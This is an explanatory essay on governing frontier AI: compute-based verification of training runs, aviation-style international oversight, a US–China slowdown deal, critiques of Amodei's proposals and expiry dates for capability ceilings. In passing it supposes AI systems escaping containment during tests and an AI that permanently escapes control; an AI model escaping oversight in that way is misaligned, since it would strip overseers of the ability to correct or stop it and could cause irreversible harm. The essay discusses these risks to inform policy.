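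Verifying what the chips are doing is much harder. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips three months, if each managed 4 × 10^14 operations a second. An installation of that size is difficult to hide. But if better methods cut the computation to a tenth, 3,200 chips would be enough. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so an inspector looking for runs above that size would have missed them. Reinforcement learning and automated research can also run on the same chips that serve customers, so inspectors would need the developer's internal records, which governments would guard as military secrets.

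An organisation modelled on aviation oversight would ask for less. It could check whether each country requires its developers to contain dangerous tests and report escapes, and let national officials inspect the companies. Countries could refuse to buy AI services from those that failed the check. But the United States could not easily join such a system while it has no federal regulator for frontier AI.

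China also has to want a deal. Amodei would both restrict China's access to chips and negotiate limits on AI that improves itself. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that these aims conflict. With few chips, China's best hope of catching up is to find better algorithms, perhaps with AI's help. A deal that banned such research and kept the chip controls would leave China permanently behind, so China would do better to refuse. The article recommends that the United States keep its controls for now and offer to lift them in exchange for a mutual slowdown, much as the Cold War powers accepted rough equality in nuclear weapons.

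The logic is sound, but the comparison also shows how risky the trade would be. During the Cold War, each side could use satellites to count the other's missile launchers. The United States would give up control of chips, which it can partly monitor, in exchange for a promise about research, which it cannot monitor. A deal could begin with promises that are easier to check. The two governments have already taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful even if neither trusts the other.

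*the limits of a coalition of democracies* goes further and calls for a United Nations process on verification and a widely accepted international body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

### Who would hold the power?

Sceptics doubt that the people proposing these limits should help to set them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei suggested slowing it. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because no government penalties back METR's evaluations.

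Whether a limit protects the leading companies depends partly on its form. If every company may improve its models by the same amount each year, the leader stays ahead. A fixed ceiling on capability protects the leader less, because it stops the leader first and lets others catch up. But expensive safeguards could still keep small companies from reaching the ceiling, and a ceiling would probably require tight control of open-weight models.

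Governments could also abuse these controls. An agency that tracked every advanced chip could deny computing power to a critic or a foreign rival. If it exempted the military, the state would own the strongest AI. An international body that could restrict models would need a way to stop its most powerful members from exempting themselves. The controls could also fail if a country secretly trained a dangerous model while the others followed the rules.

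The best argument for accepting some of these dangers is that society may not get a second chance. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, and each crash left the rest of the world intact. An AI system that permanently escaped control, or helped someone release an engineered pandemic, might leave no chance to apply the lesson. Unlike such a catastrophe, an unnecessary slowdown is something a government can reverse a year later.

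Suppose a one-year slowdown cost the world $1 trillion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The slowdown would be worth it if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Nobody can say with confidence whether it would. Delay also does some permanent harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and a slower pace could mean more such deaths.

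The possibility of irreversible harm therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence than usual, but it doesn't justify every proposed control. Legislators could guard against unjustified controls by giving any ceiling an expiry date. If a year or two is enough for the research Amodei describes, the law could lapse after two years, and its supporters would have to show what the delay had achieved before they could extend it.
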